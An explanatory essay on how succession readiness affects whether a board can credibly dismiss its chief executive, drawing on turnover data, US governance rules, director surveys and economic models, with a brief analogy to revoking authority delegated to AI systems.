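# Succession readiness as a precondition for credibly dismissing a leader

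## What makes a threat to dismiss a leader credible

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can remove them, usually without having to prove any wrongdoing. A board may still be unwilling to use this power, because someone has to run the company the next day. If it has no replacement, it may keep a chief executive it would rather lose, or may dismiss one and see them back within days, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Succession readiness is the degree to which an organisation has a replacement at hand. It is unclear how much of boards' reluctance to dismiss comes from a lack of readiness, since directors have other reasons to hold back.

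A threat to dismiss a leader is credible if the board would carry it out should the occasion arise, and the leader therefore takes it seriously. Forced turnover is the departure of a chief executive because the board dismissed them or pushed them out, however the company describes it. A ready successor is a person or system that the board has assessed, that is willing or available, and that could take over at once at a tolerable loss. A talented divisional head whom the directors have never interviewed is not ready, nor is an outsider who needs six months to leave another employer. An interim chief executive holds the post while the board looks for a permanent one, and may be able to keep the company running without being anyone's choice for the permanent job.

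Jensen Huang's departure from the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 involved most of these things. Huang resigned during a scandal over his personal relationships. The board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began a search inside and outside the company (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). Tiarsmith (2026), in *Jensen Huang Just Resigned From Nvidia*, classes the resignation as forced because the Wall Street Journal had reported a day earlier that the board was preparing to oust Huang, and he left with no other job.

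The problem also arises when an organisation hands decisions to software. An AI delegate is an AI system with authority to make and carry out decisions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Revocation means taking that authority back, and the fallback is the people, systems and procedures that then take over the work. If a manufacturer lets an AI system run its purchasing and later disbands its purchasing department, it can still switch the system off, but it would then have no way to buy parts.

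### The decision rule

A board should dismiss its chief executive when the expected gain from the successor exceeds what the change costs the company and the directors:

S − I > C + P

Here S is the value the board expects from the successor, and I is the value it expects from keeping the incumbent. C is the replacement cost, which the company bears: severance, the search, disruption and lost output. P is the directors' personal cost. The rule simplifies a model from *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (2024), by the finance economists Celentano and Mello. In their model, the personal costs include the loss of an ally, unpaid effort, damage to reputation and the risk that directors lose their own seats. Directors also give some weight to profits, and their behaviour depends only on the ratio of the personal cost to that weight. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a board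 that hates firing people from one that cares little about shareholders, so P has to represent both.

The value of keeping the incumbent includes an option value. A board that waits a year can still dismiss then, and will know more.

Readiness enters the rule in two places, the more obvious being the replacement cost, C. A prepared insider shortens the search and keeps existing projects going, so Celentano and Mello write the cost as C(1 − χ), where χ is the fraction that a succession plan saves (up to a third, by their estimates). The saving applies only if the board promotes the candidate it prepared instead of hiring an outsider.

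The effect on S comes through information. The model gives prepared insiders and unknown outsiders the same average ability, μ₀, with the same spread, σ₀. What the plan adds is a signal about the best insider, with an error of size σ_w. The board can promote that person if the signal is good and go outside if it is poor, and having this choice is worth more than an average candidate. If abilities and errors follow normal distributions, the board's estimate of the insider varies around μ₀ with standard deviation

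s = σ₀² / √(σ₀² + σ_w²)

and taking whichever of the two candidates looks better yields about μ₀ + 0.4s on average. A worthless signal makes s zero and leaves the board with μ₀, while a perfect one makes s equal to σ₀. Training may also make the insider a better manager, which the model leaves out.

The two effects can combine to change a board's decision, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the incumbent is worth 100 to the company over the coming years and an unknown outsider 110, while a change of leader would cost the company 12 and the directors the equivalent of 4. The gain of 10 is less than the total cost of 16, so the incumbent stays. Now suppose the board has assessed an insider at 115, and promoting that person would cost the company only 8. The gain of 15 exceeds the total cost of 12, so the board should make the change. The better candidate alone would not have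 justified it (15 against 16), nor would the lower cost alone (10 against 12).

A board can also find dismissal worthwhile with no successor ready if its estimate of the incumbent falls far enough, as it can after a scandal. Ewen (2026), in *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*, reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 17 exits of US chief executives to allegations of professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024. Boards also do not always wait for a permanent successor. Tiarsmith summarises a 2021 study by Paul Farah and Hui Li of 187 forced exits, in which 49% of the companies had no permanent successor to name. A missing successor therefore does not make dismissal impossible, but the study cannot show how often it prevents one, because the sample contains only boards that went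 ahead.

### Why the leader's expectations matter

The leader can work through the same calculation. Suppose the directors want the chief executive to drop an acquisition. Giving way would cost the chief executive something, k, in pride or in pay. Losing the job would cost more, L. If the chief executive thinks that refusal would lead to dismissal with probability q, it makes sense to give way when

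qL > k

If nobody is ready to take over and the board is known to be cautious, q is close to zero. A chief executive is well placed to see this, since they often know the senior staff better than the directors do. The board can then rely only on persuasion, and it may stop raising the subject.

A low dismissal rate does not show whether a board's threat to dismiss its leader is weak or strong. If the board has no successor ready, it may never attempt a dismissal, and the company appears to have a secure, long-serving leader. A company with an excellent successor in waiting could have the same record because its chief executive takes the directors' wishes seriously, so they never need to act.

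### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Celentano and Mello's sample covers 36,387 company-years from 1998 to 2018 at large US companies, most of them in the S&P 1500 index. Chief executives left in 4,219 of those company-years, or 12%. Boards forced out 1,050 of those executives, which means that about 3% of companies forced out their chief executive in an average year.

Overall departure rates have changed little since then. Between 10% and 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new chief executive in each year from 2016 to 2025, according to PwC's *Today’s CEOs* (2026). Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) reports 168 appointments in 2025, the most since 2010 but only about 11% of the index. But exits at publicly traded US companies reached a record 446 in 2025, up from 373 in 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 CEO Turnover Report*.

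Turnover then slowed. In the first half of 2026, 181 chief executives left public companies, down from 250 a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June CEO Exits Ease to 138* (2026). O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* shows S&P 500 departures falling from 36 to 30 over the same period.

All these recent counts mix retirements with dismissals. The research firm exechange tries to separate them for the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US-traded companies. Its report *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) estimates that companies forced out 41.6% of the chief executives who left in 2024 and 39.8% of those who left in 2025, compared with an average of about 33% since 2017.

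These percentages are shares of departures, not a chief executive's yearly risk of being forced out, which is much lower because most chief executives do not depart in a given year. The firm recorded 2,705 departures over nine years, or about 300 a year among some 3,000 companies. About a third of these were forced, or 100 a year, so the yearly chance of being forced out was a little over 3%, close to the figure for 1998 to 2018. In 2024, when exechange counted a record 134 forced exits, the chance was about 4.5%.

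The share can also move when boards have not changed their behaviour. If 1,000 companies have 30 dismissals and 90 voluntary departures in a year, the forced share is 25%. If voluntary departures fall to 45 the next year and dismissals stay at 30, the share rises to 40%, but a chief executive's risk of dismissal is still 3%. Voluntary departures fluctuate. Business Chief's *Why are CEO Departures Rising at Successful Companies?* describes Conference Board research which found that the succession rate in the top three performance quartiles of the S&P 500 rose from 7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The Conference Board's Ariane Marchis-Mouren attributed this partly to long-term succession planning.

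Counting forced exits is difficult because companies seldom admit to them. US securities rules require public companies to disclose a chief executive's departure within four business days, but do not explicitly require them to give a reason. Starbucks announced in August 2024 that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down", then reported the same event as a termination without cause in a regulatory filing the next day. A count that relies on stated reasons will therefore miss most dismissals. Of the 920 exits that Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded in the first half of 2026, at employers that include charities and public bodies, the firm listed 11 as terminations and 7 as differences with the board, together 2% of the total.

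Researchers get much higher figures by inferring pressure from the circumstances. Farah and Li counted an exit as forced if the chief executive was ousted, resigned under pressure, or left young and quickly with no comparable job waiting. This gave 187 forced exits out of 735, or 25%, and Celentano and Mello's data imply the same share. exechange gives a departure one point for each of nine warning signs, such as short notice or a weak share price, and counts it as forced if it scores eight or more. Because "succession issues" is one of the signs, a disorderly handover itself makes a departure more likely to be counted as forced, so the score is a poor tool for testing whether readiness affects dismissal.

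### Four explanations for low dismissal rates

A rate of 3% does not prove that boards are too reluctant, because most chief executives may deserve to stay, and some who would otherwise fail may improve because they fear dismissal. Where boards do hold back, there are four main explanations, which call for different remedies.

One possible reason boards don't dismiss a leader is that no successor is ready, which lowers S and raises C. If so, boards should dismiss leaders more often once they have an assessed candidate, even if the directors and the company's results stay the same. Outside observers find readiness hard to judge. Nineteen of the new S&P 1500 chief executives in 2025 came from their own company's board, which Spencer Stuart says suggests that some companies were not ready. O'Kelley and Combe also see directors becoming chief executives at S&P 500 companies in 2026, but suggest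 that some boards are planning for this deliberately.

The personal burden on directors of dismissing a leader could keep an incumbent in place even when an excellent successor is available. If so, dismissals should rise when someone makes inaction unpleasant for the board, as activist investors do. A record 32 chief executives resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, up from 27 in 2024, according to Barclays figures in Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*. This evidence is only suggestive, since activists also pick companies whose leaders are doing badly. The same publication quotes an adviser on why departures at technology companies halved in 2025, who says that with so much else changing, running a succession "can feel deeply unsettling". That could describe a burden on the company or on the directors, and the two are often hard to tell apart in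 what boards say about themselves.

Boards may also be slow to learn how able their chief executive is. Profits reflect luck and the predecessor's decisions as well as the current leader's ability, so a bad year or two proves little and waiting can be sensible. A ready successor would not remove this uncertainty, because it is about the incumbent. Better information about the incumbent should lead to earlier dismissals. Russell Reynolds Associates found that departures between 30 and 36 months into the job rose 79% in 2025. This could mean that boards are judging chief executives sooner, but the figure covers departures of every kind.

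Finally, incumbents may keep their possible successors weak. A chief executive typically has a large say in who gets promoted and who presents to the board, and can send a rival to run a distant division. Celentano and Mello come close to this explanation when they note that a chief executive may see succession planning as a sign of lack of confidence and retaliate. But they treat this friction as a personal cost to directors who adopt a plan, and the quality of the candidates in their model does not depend on the incumbent.

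In company data, this last explanation looks almost the same as ordinary unreadiness, because in both cases there is no strong candidate and no dismissal, but the direction of causation differs. A board that has only neglected succession can hire a search firm and start interviewing. If the chief executive is driving candidates away, the next ones will leave too, unless the directors take control of promotions. The best evidence would come from changes the incumbent did not cause, such as a competitor hiring away the heir apparent or a rule requiring the organisation to keep a replacement ready.

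## Succession planning in practice: surveys and rules

The main US rules for listed companies require some companies to publish a succession policy, or give shareholders a way to ask for one, but let directors decide whether to keep a replacement chief executive ready. Most of the evidence on how boards prepare therefore comes from surveys in which directors describe their own practice.

### What a working plan contains

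The simplest part of a succession plan is an emergency stand-in, someone who could take charge immediately if the chief executive died or fell ill.

The rest of the plan concerns the permanent job. The board writes a profile of what the next chief executive must be able to do, given where the company is heading, and assesses senior managers against it. Each serious candidate gets a development plan, which might have a finance specialist run a division for two years. The board also tracks executives at other companies. It may never hire one, but it needs the comparison to judge how good its best internal candidate is. At least once a year, the directors review all this without the chief executive present, because people seldom speak freely about replacing someone who is in the room.

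Some investors ask for much the same. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) reports that pension funds such as LIUNA want boards to review their plans annually, set criteria that reflect the company's strategy, assess candidates formally and have a separate emergency procedure. The funds also want non-emergency planning to begin three years before an expected departure. The search firm Egon Zehnder recommends at least two years and preferably three, partly because directors need that long to get to know the candidates. By either standard, a board that starts planning only when it loses confidence in its chief executive has started years too late.

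Written succession plans mostly name insiders. In Society for Corporate Governance and Deloitte's *Board Practices Quarterly* (2023), 80% of respondents with a documented plan said it named potential successors inside the company, while 13% said it named anyone outside. Only about half had written down criteria for candidates (48%) or procedures for the board (54%).

### Why an emergency name is not a ready successor

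When a chief executive dies, the board does not have to decide whether to keep the incumbent, and the stand-in only has to keep the company running. A board considering a dismissal also needs to know how good the next permanent leader would be, which it cannot learn by naming an emergency stand-in.

The stand-in may also be too close to the incumbent. A finance chief who helped design a failing strategy is an adequate replacement if the chief executive has a heart attack, but a poor choice if the board is dismissing the chief executive over that strategy.

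Dismissals can themselves be emergencies. Egon Zehnder examined 191 chief executive departures at 236 very large companies between 2014 and 2023, and classed nearly 30% as major disruptions. In 27% of those, or only about 15 cases, the company had forced the chief executive out over ethical lapses. Each time, the board needed an interim replacement immediately and a permanent successor soon afterwards.

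Stephen Miles, then a vice chairman of the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, criticised what he called the "names in boxes" approach in an account of a survey by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2010). He asked whether boards could name someone today, or whether everyone in the plan was always one to three years from being viable. A candidate who will be ready in 2029 is useful if the chief executive intends to retire then, but is little help to a board that wants a change now.

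Candidates must also want the job, but in the same survey, 65% of companies had not asked their internal candidates whether they wanted it or would accept it. Candidates may also leave before the job opens, so companies pay to keep them. Corporate Board Member's *CEO Turnover Spurs Broader Board Oversight* (2024) reports a survey of 150 public company directors, conducted with the pay consultancy Farient Advisors. Among directors whose companies used pay to retain executives, 70% said they gave succession candidates special grants of shares.

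Egon Zehnder describes chief executives who prevent directors from getting to know internal candidates, or who push for a favourite, often someone who resembles them. The HR Policy Association's *Top 10 CEO Succession Pitfalls* also includes giving the incumbent too much power. A plan can therefore name a candidate for every role and still leave the board dependent on the chief executive's opinion of those candidates.

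### The New York Stock Exchange rule

Section 303A.09 of the New York Stock Exchange's listing manual requires listed companies to adopt and publish corporate governance guidelines on seven subjects, including management succession. The guidelines should cover how the board selects and reviews the chief executive, and how it handles succession in an emergency or when the chief executive retires. The rule dates from 2003, when the exchange tightened its governance standards after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

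The rule does not mention dismissal. Cvijanović and colleagues interpret "emergency" as including it, but a board could comply with a policy that covers only illness and retirement. The rule also does not require the board to name or assess anyone.

In a law review article, O'Hare (2022) calls this approach required disclosure and considers it weaker than the British "comply or explain" system, under which a company must give its reasons for departing from a standard. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange has to publish its policy but does not have to defend it or tell shareholders if the board later ignores it.

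O'Hare read the guidelines of the 50 largest US public companies. All addressed succession, but they generally said only who was responsible for planning it, without disclosing the policies themselves. Most said that the board would discuss succession every year. Very few addressed the risk that the chief executive's presence would inhibit the discussion. One exception was Procter & Gamble, whose guidelines have the non-employee directors meet at least once a year to review the plan.

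The rule also leaves out some listed companies. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, does not require such guidelines, and the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) allows foreign companies listed in New York to follow their home country's practice instead. When Cvijanović and colleagues compared companies on the New York exchange with those listed elsewhere, disclosure of succession plans followed similar trends in both groups before and after the rule. They conclude that the rule had no outsize effect on disclosure, though it may have encouraged companies on every exchange to plan.

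### Staff Legal Bulletin 14E

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, lets shareholders put proposals to a vote in a company's voting materials under Rule 14a-8, unless an exclusion applies. One exclusion covers ordinary business, such as hiring and promoting staff. Until 2009, SEC staff let companies use this exclusion to omit proposals on chief executive succession. Those proposals generally asked the board to adopt and publish a detailed written policy, with criteria for the job and a formal assessment of candidates.

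The SEC's *Shareholder Proposals* (October 2009), better known as Staff Legal Bulletin 14E, reversed the staff's position that companies could exclude proposals about succession planning as ordinary business. The staff now regarded succession planning as a significant policy issue, so a company generally could not exclude such a proposal unless it tried to micro-manage the company by going too deeply into complex matters.

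Later accounts sometimes overstate what the bulletin required. Celentano and Mello, for example, write in *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the SEC "mandated the disclosure of succession plans" in 2009. The bulletin contains no such requirement, and its opening lines describe it as the staff's views, not a rule. A company did not have to do anything if no shareholder raised the subject. The change still gave boards a reason to prepare a policy before someone asked for one, and economists have used its timing to study the effects of planning.

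The bulletin now carries much less weight. In November 2025 the staff stopped responding to most company requests to exclude proposals, and in August 2026 they stopped responding to all of them, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). In September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents, which would leave the bulletin with no rule to interpret.

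### How ready directors say they are

In the most familiar survey, Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance questioned more than 140 chief executives and directors in spring 2010. Most came from large and mid-sized public companies in the United States and Canada, and 10% came from large private firms. Heidrick & Struggles (2010) reports that 51% could not immediately name a permanent successor if the chief executive became incapacitated tomorrow, and that 39% had no viable internal candidate. Boards spent an average of two hours a year on succession.

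Some of the survey's other results are unreliable because Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford GSB report them differently. Heidrick & Struggles reports that 69% of respondents thought they understood their internal candidates' abilities very well, while Stanford GSB reports 48%. They also give different figures (60% and 38%) for the share of companies that would keep searching outside at the same pace after finding a good insider. Neither organization explains the differences.

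Later that year, another search firm, Korn/Ferry (2010), surveyed corporate leaders around the world and found that 98% considered succession planning important, but only 35% were prepared for their chief executive to leave.

Estimates of succession readiness depend on the question and the sample, as two surveys from 2014 show. Cvijanović and colleagues cite one by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), in which directors judged only 17% of companies effective at succession planning. Stanford conducted the other with the Institute for Executive Development. Half of the boards in that survey believed they had an effective plan, according to Stanford GSB (2014), but only 25% reported an adequate pool of candidates for the top jobs. Posner adds in *Are BODs Doing Appropriate Succession Planning?* that the survey's 159 directors came from just 20 companies. Because about eight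 directors described each board, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 159.

Many more boards discuss succession than prepare for it. According to NACD's *Governance Challenges 2019 CEO Succession Planning* (2019), about 80% of directors said their boards had recently discussed succession over the next three to five years, but fewer than 19% had analysed what abilities the next chief executive would need.

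More recent figures look better. In NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2024), 30% of public company directors said their board had not identified a successor who could do the job effectively if the chief executive left tomorrow, and another 10% were unsure. About 60% therefore thought they had someone, compared with just under half in 2010. However, the two surveys had different respondents and wording, and "identified" may be a lower standard than being able to name a permanent appointee. In Corporate Board Member's 2024 survey, nearly half of directors said that if their chief executive suddenly left, the plan was to appoint an insider already marked for succession.

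None of these questions shows whether the lack of a successor has kept a chief executive in office. Spencer Stuart (2024) came closest by asking directors about their past experience, and 37% said they had delayed a change of chief executive because they lacked internal candidates. This is direct testimony that unreadiness affects timing. But the figure does not separate delayed dismissals from retirements that chief executives may have been happy to postpone. Directors may also find it easier to blame a lack of candidates than to admit they wanted to avoid a confrontation.

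*Many Companies Aren't Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* (Murray, 2022) describes research by David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts, who found that four in ten chief executives kept their jobs despite five years of worst-in-class returns on assets. Larcker attributes this to boards' aversion to the cost and risk of a search. He also says that directors find succession awkward to raise, so the same reluctance could explain both why a board has no succession plan and why it keeps an underperforming chief executive.

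Heidrick & Struggles, Korn/Ferry and Spencer Stuart, which are behind the surveys, sell searches or advice on succession, so they benefit from alarming results. But the directors who answer have an incentive to present their boards as diligent. The published figures do not show which bias is stronger.

Company filings avoid some of these problems. Cvijanović and colleagues read the filings of more than 3,000 US companies that changed chief executives between 1994 and 2010, and found that only 12.9% of the changes followed a succession plan the company had already disclosed. In 2009, 30% of the companies in their sample disclosed a plan, close to the 34% of S&P 500 boards that regularly had succession on their agendas in a Conference Board survey that year. Cvijanović and colleagues cite this similarity to argue that companies with plans usually disclose them. It is weak evidence, since a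 board can discuss succession without having a plan, and the two percentages may reflect different companies.

A disclosed plan may also be poor. An outsider who reads that a board reviews candidates every year doesn't know whether any of them could do the job. Cvijanović and colleagues did not find the disclosures to be boilerplate, and companies in their sample followed their plans in virtually all cases. That high rate is partly a product of their method, because they counted a change as planned only if the company referred to the plan when describing it.

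### What poor planning is said to cost

Consultancies and business writers often estimate the cost of bad successions. One widely quoted figure, $1.8 billion per company, comes from Strategy&, the consulting group of the accounting firm PwC. According to FM magazine's *The cost of a forced CEO succession* (2015), Strategy& calculated it by comparing how planned and forced changes of chief executive affected median shareholder returns at the world's 2,500 largest public companies, using data from 2011 to 2013.

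| Type of change | Effect in the year before | Effect in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | −0.5% | −3.5% |
| Forced | −13% | −0.6% |

Strategy& concluded that each company with a forced change of leader lost about $1.8 billion more in market value a year than it would have if the change had been planned.

But the entire gap comes from the year before the change. Companies that forced out their chief executives did 12.5 percentage points worse than the others that year, and 2.9 points better the year after. Boards tend to dismiss leaders when results are bad, so much of the earlier loss was probably a reason for the dismissal rather than a result of poor planning. A board with a successor ready might have acted sooner and avoided part of the loss, but these figures can't show how much.

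Strategy&'s categories are misleading. For 2014, it classed 86% of leadership changes as planned and the other 14% as forced, so it seems to have counted a dismissal as unplanned even if the board had spent three years preparing a successor. Cvijanović and colleagues quote a very different estimate, that 43% of changes at large companies worldwide did not follow an established succession process.

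The often repeated total of $112 billion works out to $1.8 billion at each of about 62 companies, so it is no sounder than the figure for one company. Murray mentions a study that put the cost at more than $100 billion, but describes this as the cost of appointing the wrong leader, which is a different mistake from having nobody ready. Totals as high as $1 trillion also circulate, but there too it is hard to separate the damage done by a bad succession from losses that would have occurred under any leader. A better estimate would compare companies in similar trouble, some with a successor ready and some without, and count only the losses after their boards had reason to act.

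## Models of dismissal when the successor is uncertain

In some economic models, a careful board that is unsure how good its current leader or the next one is would, under some conditions, have no succession plan and even leave the top job empty. Surveys, by contrast, usually treat a missing plan as neglect. *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026) treats a designated successor as a financial option. The company pays to employ someone it can promote later, and promotes that person only if they turn out well.

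### What the board knows and what a change costs

The company in the model has a chief executive and one designated successor, perhaps the finance chief or the head of operations. Each of them either has the ability to run the company or lacks it. An able chief executive adds 1 unit to the company's yearly cash flow, and one without ability adds nothing. The board cannot observe ability directly, so it holds two beliefs: c, the probability that the chief executive is able, and s, the probability that the successor is. (These letters are Geelen and Hajda's and do not match those in the decision rule above.)

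The board revises c by comparing the company's results with what it expected:

dc = φ² c(1 − c) × [dX − (μ + c)dt]

Here dc is the change in the belief, dX is the cash flow over a short period dt, and μ is what the company would earn in a year regardless of who led it. The bracket is the surprise in the results. The speed of learning, φ, is high when luck has little effect on cash flow. The term c(1 − c) is largest when the board thinks the odds are even and shrinks as the board becomes more certain, so a board that is nearly certain changes its mind slowly.

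In Geelen and Hajda's main example, φ is 0.5, so luck typically moves a year's cash flow by about 2 units, twice the difference an able leader makes. A year that falls short of expectations by that much lowers a 50% belief that the leader is able to about 38%, but lowers a 90% belief only to about 86%. A leader with a strong reputation can keep the job through several bad years, even under an attentive board.

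The board revises s in the same way, except that it learns from the successor's work, because only the chief executive affects cash flow.

Promoting the successor costs K, which covers severance and disruption. Hiring a chief executive from outside costs K + Φ, where Φ is the cost of the search, and hiring a new successor from outside costs Φ. In the main example K is 0.4 and Φ is 0.5, or about five and six months of an able leader's contribution. Every outside candidate has a 50% chance of being able. Chief executives leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as illness, at a rate of 10% a year, and the board discounts future cash flows at 4% a year.

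### When the board acts

Geelen and Hajda solve the model numerically and plot the board's best action for every combination of the two beliefs. The plot has five regions.

| What the board believes | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both executives are good enough | Nothing | 0 |
| The leader is good enough, but the successor is clearly worse than an outsider | Hires an outsider as the new successor | 0.5 |
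| The successor is much better than the leader | Promotes the successor and hires an outsider as the new successor | 0.9 |
| An outsider would be better than either | Hires an outsider as chief executive and keeps the successor | 0.9 |
| Both are poor | Replaces both with outsiders | 1.4 |

In one simulated history, the board is initially content to keep both the chief executive and the successor. Bad news then arrives about both, and the board gradually lowers its belief that each is able. At first it does nothing, because the likely gain from a change is smaller than its cost. Once its belief about the chief executive falls far enough, it dismisses them. Promoting the successor and hiring a new one would cost 0.9, the same as hiring an outside chief executive, so the board chooses whichever candidate it rates higher. After the bad news, that is the outsider, who starts with a 50% chance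 of being able. The weak successor stays in place for the time being.

The board dismisses its leader when its confidence in the leader falls to a threshold, which depends on s, its confidence in the successor. The threshold is lower when s is near 50% than when s is a little higher or lower, because the board would like to replace the chief executive but waits to find out whether the successor or an outsider would be better. A partly assessed successor can therefore protect a failing leader, whereas a board that knew the successor was poor would search for an outsider.

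### Leaving the job empty

Suppose the chief executive dies and the successor has not impressed the board. Someone must run the company, but the board could leave it to an interim chief executive, who in this model costs nothing and adds nothing. A permanent appointee with probability s of being able adds an expected s units a year. After allowing for discounting and for the chance that the appointee leaves, this is worth at most

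s / (0.04 + 0.10)

For someone with a 50% chance of being able, that comes to about 3.6 units. If K is higher, the board is better off appointing nobody.

The board may also hold back when the replacement cost K is lower. Waiting lets it learn more about the successor, and a mediocre appointee would probably need replacing soon, so the board would have to pay K again. In an example from Geelen and Hajda, K is 2.5, more than six times its value in their main example, and the board does not promote a low-rated successor until enough good news arrives.

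They conclude that missing plans and slow appointments can reflect good decisions rather than failures of governance. They cite surveys in which about half of boards could not name a permanent successor, and McConnell and Qi's finding that disclosing succession planning reduced the value of smaller companies and raised that of larger ones. The second finding fits the model if changing leaders costs small companies more relative to their assets. The surveys are weaker support, since a board that had ignored succession would also be unable to name a successor.

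Geelen and Hajda use "succession planning" narrowly, to mean replacing a departed chief executive immediately. A company with a high K may still want to employ and assess a successor while it delays the promotion. Their result is therefore a reason for a board to hesitate over an appointment, but not a general reason to neglect its candidates.

Learning may not account for much of the delay at real companies either. Geelen and Hajda cite Rivolta's finding that delayed appointments after unplanned departures took 112 days on average. At the learning speed in their main example, a board that began with even odds would typically revise its belief about the successor by about seven percentage points in that time. They chose that speed for illustration, and boards may learn faster in a crisis. But 112 days could equally be the time a search takes.

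A board in this model never dismisses a chief executive without appointing a permanent successor. Even the worst leader adds zero value, the same as an interim, so the board gains nothing from a dismissal alone. The model therefore cannot explain the many forced exits in Farah and Li's sample that left a company with no permanent successor. It leaves out leaders who harm the company, although those are the ones a board most needs to dismiss.

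### Why cheaper searches produce more internal promotions

Hiring a successor early is valuable because the board can learn about the person's ability before deciding whether to promote them, as in Celentano and Mello's model. Without that learning, the board would never hire a successor early, because the successor would be no better a prospect than an outsider and the company would have paid for the search years sooner. Suppose a successor has a 50% chance of being able when hired, and after some years the board will revise that estimate to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. The board promotes the successor if the estimate rises and otherwise pays to hire an outsider with a 50% chance of being able. The next leader then has a 65% chance of being able on average, compared with 50% if the board had simply hired an outsider.

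In the model, cheaper searches lead boards to appoint fewer outside chief executives, the opposite of what one would expect. A lower search cost, Φ, makes it cheaper to hire an outsider when the top job opens, but also to replace a disappointing successor before then. If searches were free, the board would replace the successor whenever its belief in the successor fell below 50%. The successor would then be at least as good a prospect as any outsider when the chief executive left, so every appointment would be internal. Geelen and Hajda prove this for free searches, and their simulations show the same tendency when Φ falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Cheaper searches also shorten chief executives' tenures, because boards replace them more readily. An efficient market for executives can therefore make a dismissal more credible even if the board never hires a chief executive from it.

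In *The Market for CEOs*, Jenter and Cziraki found that more than 80% of new chief executives at large US companies were current or former employees or board members. Geelen and Hajda would expect this if boards actively manage their successors. But the share would also be high if outside searches were very expensive, or if directors simply preferred people they knew, so it does not show which explanation is right.

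In an older model, from Hermalin's *Trends in Corporate Governance* (2003), the outsider instead has the greater option value because the board knows less about them. An unknown candidate might be superb or dreadful, and the board can keep a superb leader and dismiss a dreadful one. An insider must therefore look strictly better than the outsider to get the job, and boards that monitor their leaders more closely hire more outsiders. Hermalin's board learns about a leader after appointment and relies on being able to dismiss them, while Geelen and Hajda's learns about a candidate beforehand. Learning beforehand is safer if dismissal is expensive.

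Hermalin also predicts that outsiders will usually have shorter tenures. *CEOs hired from outside a firm are more likely to be dismissed* (2008) describes a study of 204 new chief executives by Yan Zhang of Rice University, who found this pattern but saw it as a sign of faulty hiring, since candidates know their own competence better than the board does. In both models, however, the board's estimate of an outsider is right on average. A board that overestimates outsiders would therefore gain more from assessing its own people than either model implies.

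Better knowledge of successors has two opposite effects on dismissals. At any given moment, a board with a strong successor has more reason to dismiss a weak leader. But a board that learns quickly about its successors also promotes better ones, whom it later has less reason to dismiss. In Geelen and Hajda's simulations the second effect is larger, so faster learning leads to longer tenures and fewer dismissals. A well-prepared company may therefore have a low dismissal rate because it promotes better leaders, as well as because its leaders fear dismissal.

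### Why a successful leader leaves a company exposed

So far the board has learned about its successor at a fixed speed. Geelen and Hajda then let it choose how much effort to put in, at a cost that rises steeply with the speed. The best speed is

φ* = (1 / 2√L) × s(1 − s) × √V″

where L sets the cost of learning and V″ measures how sharply the company's value curves as the belief about the successor changes. A large V″ means that news about the successor could change what the board does, and if V″ is zero or negative, the board does not study the successor at all. The formula tells the board to work hardest when it is least sure about the successor and when the answer matters most.

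While the chief executive is doing well, the board does not expect to need the successor soon, so it puts less effort into assessing that person. But in this model able leaders fall ill, die or take other jobs as often as poor ones do, and when one leaves suddenly the board knows little about the person next in line. In Hermalin's model, the more highly directors rate a chief executive, the less they monitor. Together the two models describe a board that, after a run of good years, watches both its leader and the possible replacements less closely.

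A board that has not fully assessed a successor is at less risk from a chief executive's gradual decline than from a sudden event, such as a scandal or a death. As the board loses confidence in the chief executive, it has more reason to assess the successor, and it can do so before it has to decide whether to dismiss them.

Geelen and Hajda cite several companies that struggled after celebrated leaders left, among them General Electric, Disney and Coca-Cola. Coca-Cola is an awkward example because its directors had plenty of time to assess the successor. Roberto Goizueta, who ran the company for 16 years until his unexpected death in 1997, had mentored Doug Ivester for a decade, yet the board forced Ivester out after 25 months in the job. An exceptional leader's successor will also usually look worse by comparison, however well the board has prepared.

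A stronger test would use turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of dismissal rises as company performance falls. Researchers have found that this sensitivity declines the longer a chief executive has been in office. The usual explanation is that the board has already made up its mind about the leader. Geelen and Hajda add that the board may have stopped studying the alternatives. If so, the decline should be steeper at companies that assess successors less systematically, but they do not test this prediction.

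### When the leader weakens the successor

The chief executive has been passive so far, but an earlier version of *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2024) lets the incumbent sabotage the successor, for instance by refusing to work with or train them. Sabotage turns an able successor into a poor one at rate f per year, so the board's belief s that the successor is able falls at a rate of f × s a year. At the paper's illustrative rate of 15%, a successor with a 60% chance of being able would slip to about 52% in a year without any other news.

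Whether this pays depends on how the company rewards its leader. Suppose the chief executive receives a fixed wage α for as long as they stay and owns a share β of the company. Let W be the present value of receiving 1 unit a year until they leave, and V the value of the company. Sabotage is worthwhile if

αWₛ + βVₛ < 0

where Wₛ and Vₛ are the changes in W and V when the successor improves slightly. A better successor makes the company more valuable, so Vₛ is not negative, but can shorten the incumbent's stay, which makes Wₛ negative. A leader with only shares has no reason to do damage. A leader with only a wage weakens any successor who becomes good enough to be a threat.

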